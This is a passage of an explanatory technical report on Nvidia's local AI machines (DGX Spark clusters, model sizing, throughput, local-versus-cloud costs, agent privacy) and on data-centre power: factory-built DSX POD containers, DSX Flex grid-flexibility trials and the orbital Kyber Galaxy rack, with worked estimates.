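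## Running agents and large open models on local machines

A company that wants to keep its code and documents private has to run both the agent and the language model on its own hardware. The Vera RTX Pro servers won't go on sale until 2027, but Nvidia already offers three smaller kinds of machine for this: RTX Spark laptops and compact desktops, DGX Spark, and DGX Station. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) describes the software and models Nvidia announced in Washington for these smaller machines.

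### Three classes of machine

RTX Spark and DGX Spark have nearly the same hardware. Each has a 20-core Arm CPU, a Blackwell GPU and up to 128 GB of memory, and can do up to a million billion four-bit calculations a second (1 petaflop). The CPU and GPU share the memory, so a model can use most of it. A single RTX Pro 6000 card has only 96 GB of memory but reads it about six times as fast. The DGX Spark reads 273 GB a second, which LMSYS (2025) identified as its main bottleneck for AI work.

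RTX Spark and DGX Spark differ in operating system and networking. RTX Spark is a Windows PC, and the desktop version has ten-gigabit Ethernet, according to Walker (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*. DGX Spark runs DGX OS, Nvidia's version of Ubuntu Linux, and has a ConnectX-7 network card that is 20 times as fast, so it is better for linking several machines.

DGX Station is a much larger and more expensive workstation. It has about 750 GB of memory, according to Nvidia's specification, but only about a third of that is the fast memory attached to the GPU. It comes with Linux or Windows, and Walker reports that Windows Server 2028 will support the Windows version.

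| | RTX Spark | DGX Spark | DGX Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Up to 128 GB | 64 or 128 GB | About 750 GB |
| Peak speed with four-bit numbers | Up to 1 petaflop | Up to 1 petaflop | Up to 20 petaflops |
| Price in October 2026 | Laptops from $2,599 | $4,999 or $6,995 | Depends on the manufacturer |
| Operating system | Windows; Linux experimental | DGX OS (Linux) | Linux or Windows |
| Best suited to | One person's agent alongside office programs | Developing and testing models, small clusters | One large model shared by a team |

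The first tests of RTX Spark were mostly favourable. *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks* (Chiappetta, 2026) reports leading AI performance and a strong GPU, but also a high price and low single-core CPU scores. Weak single-core performance could slow an agent's ordinary tools, which often run one step at a time. The $2,599 base model presumably has much less than 128 GB of memory.

On a laptop, an agent also competes with the programs its owner is using. Nvidia has added a setting that gives GPU priority to either the foreground program or the background agent (Rastogi, 2026, *Thin, Light and Built for Everything*). A compact desktop avoids much of the problem because it can run the agent overnight while the owner takes the laptop elsewhere.

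DGX Spark prices rose sharply in the autumn because of worldwide demand for memory chips. Until September, the 128 GB model had a list price of $4,699, and some buyers paid close to the launch price of $3,999. In October, the 128 GB model went up to $6,995, and Nvidia's partners introduced a 64 GB version at $4,999, according to Funk (2026) in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*. Kampman (2026) confirmed in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* that the two versions are otherwise identical.

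The cheaper version is a poor deal for anyone who needs memory, at $78 per gigabyte compared with $55 for the larger one. It also has slightly too little memory for gpt-oss-120b, a popular open model that takes up 65 GB.

### Connecting several DGX Sparks

A DGX Spark has two fast network ports, so three machines can each connect directly to the other two. Four can form a ring, in which data for the machine opposite passes through a neighbour. Delgado gives four as the limit for direct connections. Eight machines need a separately purchased network switch, a box that connects each machine to all the others.

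Nvidia's Sync app sets up clusters, and its December version handles up to eight machines. OpenZeka's *Building a High-Speed AI Cluster with 4 DGX Spark Systems* describes a cluster with a separate ordinary network for management. The cluster's fast links carried about 200 gigabits a second, close to their rated speed, with a delay of one to three microseconds.

That is 25 GB a second, about a tenth of the speed at which each machine reads its own memory. The gain from clustering therefore depends on how often the machines have to exchange data.

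Training a small model needs relatively few exchanges between machines. In Nvidia's test, eight DGX Sparks trained a 20-layer nanochat model with 896.5 million parameters (weights). NVIDIA (2026) reported that they were 7.79 times as fast as one machine, which is 97.4% of the ideal eightfold speedup. A model of this size fits on one machine, so each machine presumably trained its own copy on different text and only had to share its corrections after each step.

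Generating text with one shared model is harder, because the machines have to combine partial results in every layer for every token. Eight machines running the open model Qwen3.8-27B generated 52 tokens a second, compared with about 12 on one. Nvidia puts the speed-up at 4.43 times, or 55% of a perfect eightfold gain. Without new communication software called RoCEnante, the speed-up was 3.05 times, or 38%.

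Qwen3.8-27B fits on one DGX Spark, so a company with many users would do better to run eight separate copies. Linking the machines makes sense if a single user needs faster answers or the model is too large for one machine.

Some buyers will want a cluster just to learn how clusters work, and two machines are enough for that. StorageReview's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Cluster Review* suggests that this use may matter more to Nvidia's customers than running a huge model, because Nvidia supplies guides and sample programs that make the machines useful for teaching.

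### What fits in a terabyte

Eight DGX Sparks, with 128 GB of memory each, have 1,024 GB in total. Muse Spark Open, a coding model that Meta released in October, has 816 billion parameters. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, its weights take up 408 GB. By that calculation, four machines, with 512 GB in total, would be enough.

Four-bit model files take up more than half a byte per parameter. GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters, which would take up 377 GB at half a byte each, but Nvidia's four-bit version is about 470 GB. The format also stores scaling numbers, and developers often keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. If Muse Spark Open has the same overhead, its weights would take up about 510 GB.

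The operating system and other programs also use some of each machine's memory, leaving about 121 GB usable, according to measurements in the documentation of llama_cpp_ex, a software library for running models. Four machines therefore have 484 GB usable, which is too little for Muse Spark Open, and eight have 968 GB.

vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for running models, points out that the CPU and GPU share the same pool of memory. The other 460 GB or so therefore has to hold the KV cache for every conversation, as well as working space for the model software, the agent's sandbox and the files its tools have open.

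The cache can be the largest of these. Muse Spark Open accepts prompts of up to a million tokens. At the 0.33 MB per token assumed earlier for the Cerebras example, a prompt of that length would need 330 GB. Newer models often store less per token, but a company shouldn't expect several people to be able to use million-token prompts at once.

Some open models are too large even for eight machines. Mistral Large 4 needs more than 1 TB of GPU memory, according to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026), so it would fit only after further compression.

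Enthusiasts have compressed models much more heavily. In *Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B*, a user on Nvidia's developer forum reported running a 550-billion-parameter model on two machines at roughly two bits per parameter. It generated about 5 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 100 seconds. A smaller model at four bits would be faster and might well give better answers.

### How fast a large model responds

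Muse Spark Open generates up to 600 tokens a second for each user on a GB300 NVL72 rack, according to Nvidia's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta’s Muse Spark Open* (2026). The rack needs more than 100 kilowatts. Nvidia has published instructions for running the model on eight DGX Sparks, but it tested that cluster in October with GLM 5.3, a model of about the same size.

| People using GLM 5.3 at once | Tokens a second for each | Total tokens a second |
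|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 |
| 4 | 21 | 51 |
| 8 | 18 | 67 |

The total for eight people is well below 8 × 18, probably because each person sometimes waits while the cluster processes the others' prompts.

Around 30 tokens a second is a reasonable guess for Muse Spark Open too. The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 42 billion. At the file size estimated above, the cluster has to read about 26 GB per token. Its eight machines can read a combined 2,184 GB a second, which allows at most 83 tokens a second before any network delays. Software that drafts several tokens at a time can raise that limit.

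Thirty tokens a second is faster than most people read, so it is fast enough for chat. Agents also need fast prompt processing because they take in much more text. The cluster processed GLM 5.3 prompts at 1,600 tokens a second. At that rate, a 100,000-token prompt takes about a minute and a million-token prompt takes more than ten minutes. Both would probably take longer in practice, since Nvidia tested with prompts of only about 8,000 tokens. After the first prompt, the agent can reuse the cache, so the cluster has to process only new material.

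An eight-card Vera RTX Pro server would have 768 GB of memory, less than the cluster of eight DGX Sparks, but would read it almost six times as fast. It would also use several times as much electricity. The cluster needs no server room and costs $55,960 at October prices, not including the switch.

### Choosing an open model

Delgado named four models in connection with the December launches, but two of them had not yet been released. Each model has its own licence, which may limit commercial use or using the model's output to train other models, so a company should read the licence before building a product on the model.

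Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027, is the first of Nvidia's next family of language models. Nvidia designed it to stay efficient as the context gets longer, so that one GPU can serve more users. 杨 reports up to five times the throughput in coding, mathematics and multilingual tests but doesn't say which model Nvidia compared it with. Throughput measures how fast a model generates tokens, so the figure doesn't show whether its answers are more accurate.

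Nemotron 3.5 Decision, due in mid-December, is far smaller. Its 8 billion parameters take up about 4 GB at four bits each, so it can stay in memory on a laptop next to a larger model. One of its uses is choosing which model should handle a request.

In *Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in vLLM on one GB10*, Anand D N (2026) ran Inkling 2 Mini, a model from the American AI company Thinking Machines, on a machine with the DGX Spark's GB10 chip. After a few days of tuning, the model generated 101 tokens a second for one request and 196 in total for four. It read a prompt of about 32,000 tokens in 9.7 seconds. It used 36% of the memory, which left room to run Qwen3.8-27B as well. These results make it a practical choice for an agent that takes many short steps, if its answers are good enough for the work.

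Nvidia promises "higher first-attempt accuracy" on coding tasks with Muse Spark Open. The model also accepts images, audio and video, so a developer could give it a screen recording of a bug.

Speed tests can make a weak model look attractive. In *Does the code compile?*, Ivanov (2026) gave five older open models six programming tasks on a single GB10 machine. Each model attempted every task five times, and an attempt succeeded only if the finished program passed hidden tests.

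| Model | Size on disk | Attempts that passed | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18 GB | 28 of 30 | 31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | 26 of 30 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 GB | 25 of 30 | 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | About 30 GB | 17 of 30 | 95 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 17 GB | 15 of 30 | 86 |

The two fastest models passed the fewest tests, and one of them was Nvidia's own. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the largest file, didn't win either, though Ivanov had to compress it to about two bits per parameter to fit it on the machine. With only six tasks, the differences among the top three models are too small to rank them. gpt-oss-120b passed all six on the first run and looked like the winner, but it solved one task, which involved running several jobs at once, in only one of five attempts.

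Nvidia has since sped up Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with a feature called DSpark, which raised its output on a 64 GB DGX Spark from 73 to 127 tokens a second, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* (2026). The extra speed will be of little use to a developer who has to throw away half the results.

Speed also depends heavily on settings. Nvidia measured about 12 tokens a second for Qwen3.8-27B on one DGX Spark, while OpenZeka's *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark* gives instructions for reaching 48. The faster setup uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. OpenZeka also cites the model's score of 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, as the highest among open models with fewer than 40 billion parameters.

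### Portable Computer, Arc and data that leaves the device

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Portable Computer in August for people who want a local agent without having to assemble one. The app combines the model, agent software, tools and a sandbox. It requires a paid Perplexity subscription and either a DGX Spark or an RTX graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory (Nuñez, 2026, *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer*). At launch, users could choose between Qwen3.8-27B and Perplexity's own version of it.

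In a demonstration, the agent went through a folder of tax and investment documents and found unnecessary fees without sending any of the documents to a cloud model. Perplexity found that small models such as Qwen3.8-27B struggle with more than about 100,000 tokens, although Qwen3.8-27B accepts 260,000. Perplexity's app therefore keeps the instructions short and loads extra tools only when the task needs them.

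The first version ran on Linux. In December, Perplexity was about to add OpenShell to the Windows app as a beta, so that the user's own rules would limit the agent. Portable Computer already had an always-on sandbox, and the agent software disables itself if the sandbox isn't available. Users who switch to the beta may want to check that it is as strict as the existing sandbox.

By default, the model, the files and the work stay on the machine. Data can still leave it in several ways:

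- The local model may be unable to manage a step. Portable Computer then asks permission to send that step to a more powerful model in the cloud.
- The agent may use a connected service such as Gmail, Google Drive, GitHub or Slack. In another demonstration, it analysed a file of customer data locally and then posted the results to Slack.
- The agent may search the web, and its search terms can reveal what the user is working on.

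A user who wants complete privacy should refuse the cloud steps, disconnect the outside services and block the network in the sandbox. The agent will then be unable to do some of its work.

ServiceNow's office agent, Arc, also runs on OpenShell. It uses Nvidia's NeMo Switchyard, a program that sends each request to a suitable model. A request to rename some files can go to a small model, while a question about a complicated contract goes to a larger one. In an Nvidia test on eight DGX Sparks, Switchyard as much as tripled total throughput when most requests went to a smaller model, and the answers were as good as those of Qwen alone on a test of tool use.

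In that test, every model ran on the cluster, so the requests stayed there. Switchyard can also choose between local and cloud models. It does so automatically in Hermes Agent, another program for RTX Spark, whereas Portable Computer asks first.

Routing by difficulty can conflict with privacy. A complicated contract may be the most confidential document in the company and also the most likely to go to the larger model. A safer arrangement checks for sensitive material first and keeps it local, however hard the question is. NVIDIA describes a router that does this, sending email and company data to an open model on a DGX Spark and general reasoning to the cloud. As a further safeguard, an administrator can set a network rule that blocks the cloud model for any agent with access to the contracts folder.

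### Installing Linux on an RTX Spark

RTX Spark machines come with Windows. In December, experimental versions of two Linux systems became available for them: Ubuntu, from the British company Canonical, and Omarchy, a system for developers that Delgado calls "agentic-first". Installation takes three main steps.

1. Check that the exact model is compatible. Canonical publishes a list for Ubuntu, while Omarchy initially supports only ASUS and Dell machines.
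2. Install every available update in Windows and restart. ASUS laptops also need firmware updates from the MyASUS app.
3. Create a bootable USB drive and follow the setup guide for the chosen system. Both guides explain how to keep Windows on the same machine.

Nvidia warns that compatibility may vary with the device and the task. On an experimental system, functions such as sleep, Wi-Fi or the camera may fail, and an update may break something that worked before. Changing the disk's partitions can also make Windows and its files inaccessible. The owner should first back up the files, save the disk's encryption recovery key and make a Windows recovery drive.

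Another reason to keep Windows is that the firmware updates in the second step come through Windows programs, so someone who deletes Windows may have trouble installing later updates.

Many people can avoid the risk. Windows Subsystem for Linux runs Linux development tools inside Windows, and Walker says RTX Spark supports it. A developer who needs full Linux for daily work can buy a DGX Spark, which runs Linux as standard.

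### When a local machine costs less than the cloud

Nvidia and Perplexity both point out that local models have no charge per token. The buyer pays for the machine and its electricity instead, so whether this is cheaper depends on how many tokens the machine generates before it needs replacing.

Suppose a company buys one 128 GB DGX Spark at the October 2026 price of $6,995 and runs Inkling 2 Mini on it for 2,000 hours a year, roughly normal office hours. At the 195.7 tokens a second that Anand D N measured with four simultaneous requests, that comes to 1.41 billion tokens a year. If the machine draws 200 watts, electricity at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $72 a year.

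If a cloud service charged $1 per million generated tokens for a comparable model, the same tokens would cost $1,409 a year. The company would save $1,337 a year and recover the October purchase price after 5.2 years, by which time the machine would probably be obsolete. At September's list price of $4,699, it would have taken 3.5 years. If the agent worked day and night, the company would recover even the October price in about 14 months.

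The cloud price, power use and electricity price in this example are assumptions, so the table shows how much a cloud service would have to charge for the purchase to break even over three years. The cluster runs GLM 5.3 for eight people at 67 tokens a second, and its cost excludes the switch.

| | Hours a year | Tokens a year | Hardware and electricity a year | Break-even cloud price per million tokens |
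|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DGX Spark | 2,000 | 1.41 billion | $2,404 | $1.71 |
| One DGX Spark | 8,760 | 6.17 billion | $2,647 | $0.43 |
| Eight DGX Sparks | 2,000 | 0.48 billion | $19,229 | $39.86 |
| Eight DGX Sparks | 8,760 | 2.11 billion | $21,176 | $10.02 |

The cluster costs about 23 times as much per token as the single machine, because it needs eight times the hardware and generates about a third as many tokens. If a cloud service charged $3 per million tokens for GLM 5.3, a cluster in constant use would take almost 15 years to pay for itself. For most companies, privacy will be a better reason than cost to buy a cluster.

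These calculations count only generated tokens. Cloud services also charge for prompts, which makes the local machine more competitive on cost, but reading prompts takes time that machine could spend generating text. No office keeps four requests running for eight hours a day, so the real cost per token will be higher than the table shows. Staff time may cost more than electricity, since one day of an engineer's work can cost more than a year of electricity for a DGX Spark.

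Before buying hardware, a company can compare costs by renting the same open model in the cloud for a month and using it for work that isn't confidential. If the cloud bill is $100 and the electricity for a DGX Spark would be about $6, the machine would take more than six years to pay for itself.

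## Building and powering data centers: containers, flexible demand and orbit

The hardest problem for a data center operator is often getting enough electricity. *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nscale can't get enough power from the grid for what was to be the UK's largest AI supercomputer. In Washington, Nvidia promoted three ways to add computing capacity: assembling data centers in a factory, making their power use flexible so that grids can accept more of them, and putting them in orbit.

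### What a DSX POD contains

DSX POD is a reference design, so Nvidia supplies the plans and its partners build, install and support the product. Foxconn's Houston plant will be the first to build it, according to 财联社's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元 预计2027年初交付* (2026). Foxconn showed its version at its technology event this autumn. The container holds computing racks, networking equipment, power distribution and liquid cooling, as DIGITIMES's *Foxconn extends AI strategy to data center system integration* (2026) describes.

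The racks belong to Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, so even one container needs a high-capacity power connection. If it held eight NVL72 racks (an assumed number) at up to 250 kW each, it would need up to 2 MW.

In a conventional project, the operator chooses a site, designs the power and cooling, installs racks and cables, and only then tests the network and the whole cluster. A delay at any step holds up the later ones. In October, NVIDIA (2026) explained that with the POD, factory staff install the racks in the container and test the complete unit while another crew prepares the foundations, power supply and outside network connections. Once the container arrives, the crew connects it and switches it on.

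A full rack weighs well over a tonne, and its pipes, cables and connectors have to remain within specification after a long truck journey. A pipe joint that was tight in Houston may leak on arrival, so the crew will presumably have to repeat some of the factory's tests.

Nvidia acknowledges that factory-built data centers are not new. Microsoft and Amazon's AWS already offer modular ones, but for different markets and with different power needs, according to *Nvidia DSX POD targets AI factories* (Chang, 2026). Nvidia's version is for large AI installations, and the company still considers ordinary construction a good option for many customers.

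### What the 14 days cover

Nvidia says a POD can be running at a prepared site in as little as 14 days, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days* (2026). The 14 days exclude choosing the site, getting permits and connecting it to the grid, as 中金在线 points out. They also exclude the time spent building the container in the factory, if the count starts when the container arrives.

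Suppose an operator needs 18 months for permits, the grid connection and site works, followed by six months for a conventional installation. A POD would cut the installation to two weeks, making it 13 times as fast, but would shorten the whole project only from 24 months to about 18.5. If waiting for the grid connection extended the preparation to four years, the project would take 48.5 months instead of 54, a saving of 10%. Operators that already have power and empty land would gain the most.

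The first containers are due in early 2027, so no customer has timed a deployment, and the 14 days are Nvidia's forecast for a good case. A buyer should have the contract state how many containers the promise covers and what counts as "deployed". The word could mean that the racks have power, the cluster has passed its tests, or it's serving customers, and these dates may be weeks apart.

Cooling can also affect preparation time, since a data center that evaporates a lot of water may have trouble getting a permit. Nvidia's wider DSX design uses dry coolers, which release heat into the outside air as a car radiator does. Patrizio reports Nvidia's estimate that these coolers would save a 2 GW installation 54 million litres of cooling water a day, or about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour.

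### How a data center responds to the grid

Grid companies have to build enough power plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of that equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. "We don't have a supply problem — we have a peak problem," said Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, in a statement published by Pipeline. If a data center can use less power during those hours, it may be able to connect to the grid without waiting for new equipment.

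Nvidia's DSX Flex software is meant to make this possible. It works with software from Emerald AI, a startup in which Nvidia has invested. The grid company sends a signal asking for a certain reduction, and the software divides that reduction among GPUs, racks and jobs, according to Nvidia's *Blowing Off Steam*. Customers can label their jobs in advance to show which ones the software may slow, pause or reschedule. Emerald's AI agents can also predict which jobs can be adjusted this way, according to Nvidia's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*.

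Suppose a data center's GPUs draw 100 MW and the grid company asks for 25 MW less. 40 MW goes to answering users' questions, 40 MW to training models, and 20 MW to processing documents that nobody needs until tomorrow. The software leaves the GPUs answering questions alone and pauses the document jobs, which frees perhaps 18 MW because idle GPUs still use some electricity. It gets the other 7 MW by lowering the power limit of the GPUs that are training models, so they run at a lower clock speed and voltage. Their power use normally falls by a larger percentage than their speed.

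The software also has to restart the jobs gradually. If all the paused GPUs restarted together and ran harder to make up the lost work, the data center could cause a second peak in demand just as the first was ending.

A related Nvidia program, MaxLPS, reduces waste all the time rather than on request. Servers, batteries, pumps and chillers share their measurements, so a pump can slow down when the racks it cools run below full power, according to Pixel Magazine's *Nvidia quer datacenters mais verdes, mas não é por amor ao planeta* (2026). Nvidia says MaxLPS can produce the same number of tokens with up to 30% less power.

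### The test in Iceland

Nscale tried both programs at its data center in Iceland. After a simulated grid signal, it cut the participating GPUs' power use by about 25% for 30 minutes, 中金在线 reports.

With 100 MW of GPUs, the same cut would give

100 MW × 0.25 × 0.5 hours = 12.5 MWh

The 25 MW reduction is about the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Most of the 12.5 MWh would probably be used later rather than saved, since the paused jobs still have to run. The grid still benefits because the demand moves to a less busy time.

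Cutting GPU power by 25% would reduce a whole site's power use by a smaller percentage. According to Pixel Magazine, a 100 MW data center typically reserves up to 20 MW for losses, power peaks and support equipment such as cooling. That leaves at least 80 MW for computing, some of which goes to CPUs, storage and network switches. If the GPUs draw 60 MW, the cut saves 15 MW, or 15% of the site's capacity, plus a little from reduced cooling. If the cut applies to only half the GPUs, the saving is 7.5%.

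The Icelandic test may have been much smaller than these examples. Lenovo, which supplied equipment for Nscale's site in Iceland, puts the site's size at almost 7,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. At 1.4 kW each, together they would draw 9.8 MW, so if the test took place there, it can't have freed more than about 2.5 MW. 中金在线 doesn't say how many GPUs took part or how much their work slowed down.

### Longer and more demanding trials

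Two earlier trials are better evidence for the method.

| | Phoenix, May 2025 | London, December 2025 | Iceland, reported December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Timed to a real peak on a hot day | More than 200 simulated events over five days | One simulated signal |
| Equipment | A GPU cluster | 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and the equipment around them | Participating GPUs only |
| Power reduction | 25% | Up to 40% | About 25% |
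| Length | Three hours, after a 15-minute ramp | Varied | 30 minutes |

Demand on Phoenix's local utility, Salt River Project, peaked at 6 p.m. on a day of heavy air-conditioning use. On such a day, a three-hour cut in power use is far more useful than a 30-minute one. The cluster returned to normal without exceeding its earlier power use, so it caused no second peak. The journal Nature Energy later published the results.

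The partners in the London trial asked for a wider variety of power reductions, according to Electrical Review's *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand*. They also measured the power used by all the computing equipment, not just the GPUs. Steve Smith of National Grid, one of the partners, considers this an advance on the American tests.

But 96 GPUs are very few. At the 135 kW given earlier for a 72-GPU GB300 rack, they and their supporting equipment would draw about 180 kW, and a 40% cut would free 72 kW.

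In National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, the partners say the power reductions came "without disrupting critical workloads". That claim doesn't cover flexible jobs, which slow down or stop to free up the power. A customer who pays a low price for overnight processing may not mind the delay, but one with a training run due by Friday might.

The first large test should come from Virginia. Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) describes Aurora, a 96 MW data center that Digital Realty was building there, as the software's first commercial use. Aurora is more than 500 times the size of the London cluster. In March 2026, the energy news site Enlit reported that Nvidia expected to use DSX Flex on a commercial scale at its Virginia research center, apparently the same site, by the end of the year. 中金在线's summary of the December announcements includes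 the Icelandic result but none from Virginia.

### How much capacity flexibility could free

ERCOT's *Increasing Compute Density Agentic and Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presentation promoting Nvidia's DSX, puts the gain at 10 GW or more in Texas alone, where ERCOT runs the grid. Emerald AI claims up to 100 GW for the whole US, in an announcement carried by Latitude Media. That is about 13% of the country's peak demand of roughly 750 GW. Both estimates come from companies that would profit from them. The trials so far can't confirm either figure, because they show that a cluster can cut its power but not how much spare capacity the grid has.

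The Texas estimate assumes "0.5% load flexibility". If this means that a data center gives up 0.5% of the electricity it could use in a year, it loses the equivalent of 44 hours at full power. If it cuts its power by 25% each time, the cuts add up to 175 hours, or 58 events as long as the one in Phoenix. The data center would have to repeat the Phoenix cut more than once a week on average, and in practice on several days in a row during a heat wave.

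An operator should still find this attractive, because if flexibility gets a data center connected one year earlier, the extra year of work is worth 200 times the annual loss. Sivaram, Emerald AI's founder, calls the idea a "flexible-load fast track" and hopes to combine it with 99.999% reliability, according to Fortune (2026).

The grid company takes the larger risk. If it connects 1,000 MW of data centers that have agreed to drop to 750 MW when asked, and they don't, it may have to cut off other customers. It will want penalties, or equipment that can enforce the limit. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported in June that utilities and data center companies were still looking for common operating guidelines. They need to agree on how much notice a data center gets, how often the utility can ask for a cut and how long each cut lasts.

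Flexibility can help where the grid is full for only 100 hours a year. But if the local line is too small for the data center even when demand is ordinary, the data center has to wait for a bigger line or generate its own power.

### What the energy companies have agreed to

Nvidia's partners have committed to little so far. Constellation joined a group of six energy companies in March, when NVIDIA (2026) announced the collaboration with Emerald AI. The companies will evaluate ways to power flexible data centers, including projects with power plants on the same site, according to Enlit. The agreement does not commit them to build a plant or buy a fixed amount of flexibility.

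Silicon Valley Power, the city-owned electric utility in Santa Clara, California, has gone further and started a pilot with Emerald AI and Nvidia. The utility's director, Nico Procos, said the pilot would help it "evaluate practical tools" for keeping power reliable and affordable, according to the City of Santa Clara. The Silicon Valley Voice's *At SVP, AI Drives Electricity Demand* places the pilot at an Nvidia data center, while the business news site BeBeez places it at a multi-megawatt site run by Centersquare. Both could be right if Nvidia rents space at the Centersquare site.

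The utility has good reason to be interested, because data centers use 60% of its electricity. If all of them could cut their demand by 25%, the city's total would fall by 15%. Many of them probably run ordinary websites and business software, though, and a program that pauses AI jobs won't help much with those.

中金在线 lists the French energy company ENGIE among the partners but doesn't describe its role. In its own summary, NVIDIA (2026) mentions "energy leaders" who are helping data centers adjust their demand to grid conditions.

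### Kyber Galaxy and the case for orbit

A data center in orbit needs no grid connection. Nvidia and SpaceX are designing Kyber Galaxy, a satellite version of the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack with the same processors. SpaceX plans to carry it from 2027 on its Starmind satellites, which its Starship rocket would launch, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*.

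Nvidia has changed the rack so that it takes up about a third of the usual space and has no internal cables. In orbit, a charged particle can hit a memory cell and turn a 0 into a 1, so the system has to detect such errors and recover from them. Nvidia also chose materials that release little vapour, because in a vacuum the vapour from ordinary plastics and glues can settle on lenses and other surfaces.

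Ian Buck of Nvidia told reporters that the rack weighs about half a tonne. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) notes that this figure may not include the radiators, solar panels or the rest of the satellite.

NVIDIA (2026) gives two reasons for putting data centers in orbit. They could take over AI work from Earth, using sunlight for power and radiators for cooling, and they could analyse satellite images close to where satellites take them. TechSpot finds the second reason more concrete.

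A satellite that has collected 1 TB of images needs 2.2 hours to send them down at one gigabit a second. If it can see a ground station for ten minutes at a time, that takes about 13 passes. A model in orbit could search the images for forest fires and send down a short list of coordinates within minutes. But the imaging satellite would need a fast link to send its images to the satellite with the GPUs. A single small chip on the imaging satellite may also be enough to spot a fire, which would make the 72 GPUs unnecessary for this task.

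### How big the radiators would be

On Earth, liquid carries the heat out of the rack and the outside air takes it away. A satellite has no air around it and can lose heat only by radiating it. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

heat radiated = ε × σ × A × T⁴

A is the area of the surface and T is its temperature in kelvins. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

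Nvidia hasn't disclosed Kyber Galaxy's power use, so this estimate uses 180 to 250 kW, the range estimated for the rack on Earth. It assumes flat panels with an emissivity of 0.9 that radiate from both sides, with each side absorbing 100 watts per square metre from the Earth and from reflected sunlight.

At 50 °C, or 323 K, each side radiates 0.9 × 617 = 555 watts per square metre. Subtracting the absorbed heat leaves 455 a side, or about 910 for both sides.

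| Radiator temperature | Panel area for 180 kW | Panel area for 250 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 273 m² | 379 m² |
| 50 °C | 198 m² | 274 m² |
| 70 °C | 148 m² | 206 m² |

At 50 °C, the smaller panel is about the size of a singles tennis court. Hotter radiators can be much smaller, but the chips must be hotter than the radiator to shed heat, and may wear out sooner as a result.

The solar panels would be larger. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, so panels that convert 30% of it need 490 m² to supply 200 kW. That area is enough in an orbit that stays in sunlight nearly all the time. In many low orbits, a satellite spends up to 35 minutes of every 95 in the Earth's shadow. With 35 minutes of shadow, it would need about 780 m² of panels and a battery that can deliver 117 kWh on each orbit.

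This suggests that the half tonne covers only the rack. If radiators weigh 5 kg per square metre, including pipes and liquid, 220 m² of radiators would weigh 1.1 tonnes, more than twice as much as the rack they cool.

### Whether it could pay

SpaceX founder Elon Musk said in Nvidia's announcement that "the most economically compelling place to put compute will be space." That depends mainly on launch costs, and Musk made the plan conditional on a fully reusable Starship.

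Free electricity alone doesn't justify launching a data center into orbit. On Earth, electricity for a 200 kW rack running constantly costs $140,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $700,000 over five years. Assuming the whole satellite weighs 3 tonnes, the five-year saving is about $230 per kilogram. Launch prices have so far been in the thousands of dollars per kilogram.

The operator also avoids paying for a building. At an assumed $12 million per megawatt, the rack's share of a data center on Earth is $2.4 million, which raises the saving to about $1,030 per kilogram. That saving would have to cover both the launch and the satellite. The building could also house several later generations of racks, while the satellite is useful only as long as the rack it was launched with.

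Orbit looks better if the operator can't get power on Earth at any price. Matching a data center with 100 MW of racks would take 500 such satellites. Together they would weigh 1,500 tonnes and need 15 Starship flights at 100 tonnes each, assuming the folded panels fit. SpaceX could conceivably launch them in less time than some grid companies take to build a power line.

Experts quoted by TechSpot expect data centers in space to remain years away because of unclear economics, radiation, debris, heat and latency. For a chatbot, latency may be the smallest of these problems, because a signal takes only about 2 milliseconds to travel 550 km, although relays between satellites would add to that. Repairs are a bigger worry, because no technician will visit a Starmind satellite to replace a failed part, which can be done the same day on Earth. One failed pump could stop all 72 GPUs, and if 3% of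 them failed each year, ten would be gone after five years.

No Kyber Galaxy system is operating in orbit. 杨 describes the project as a reference architecture that still depends on launch costs, reliable hardware, cooling and long-term maintenance. Nvidia hasn't given a firm delivery date or named any customer besides SpaceX. Even if the first satellite launches in 2027, it will take several years to learn how long its GPUs last.

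## Tracking the US factories and training programmes

Foxconn's plant in Houston, which will build the DSX POD containers, is near the end of a long supply chain. Nvidia wants to bring much of that chain to the United States, and in December it listed ten companies that make parts of its systems there or plan to. Nvidia helps pay for only a few of their plants.

### From the wafer to the finished rack

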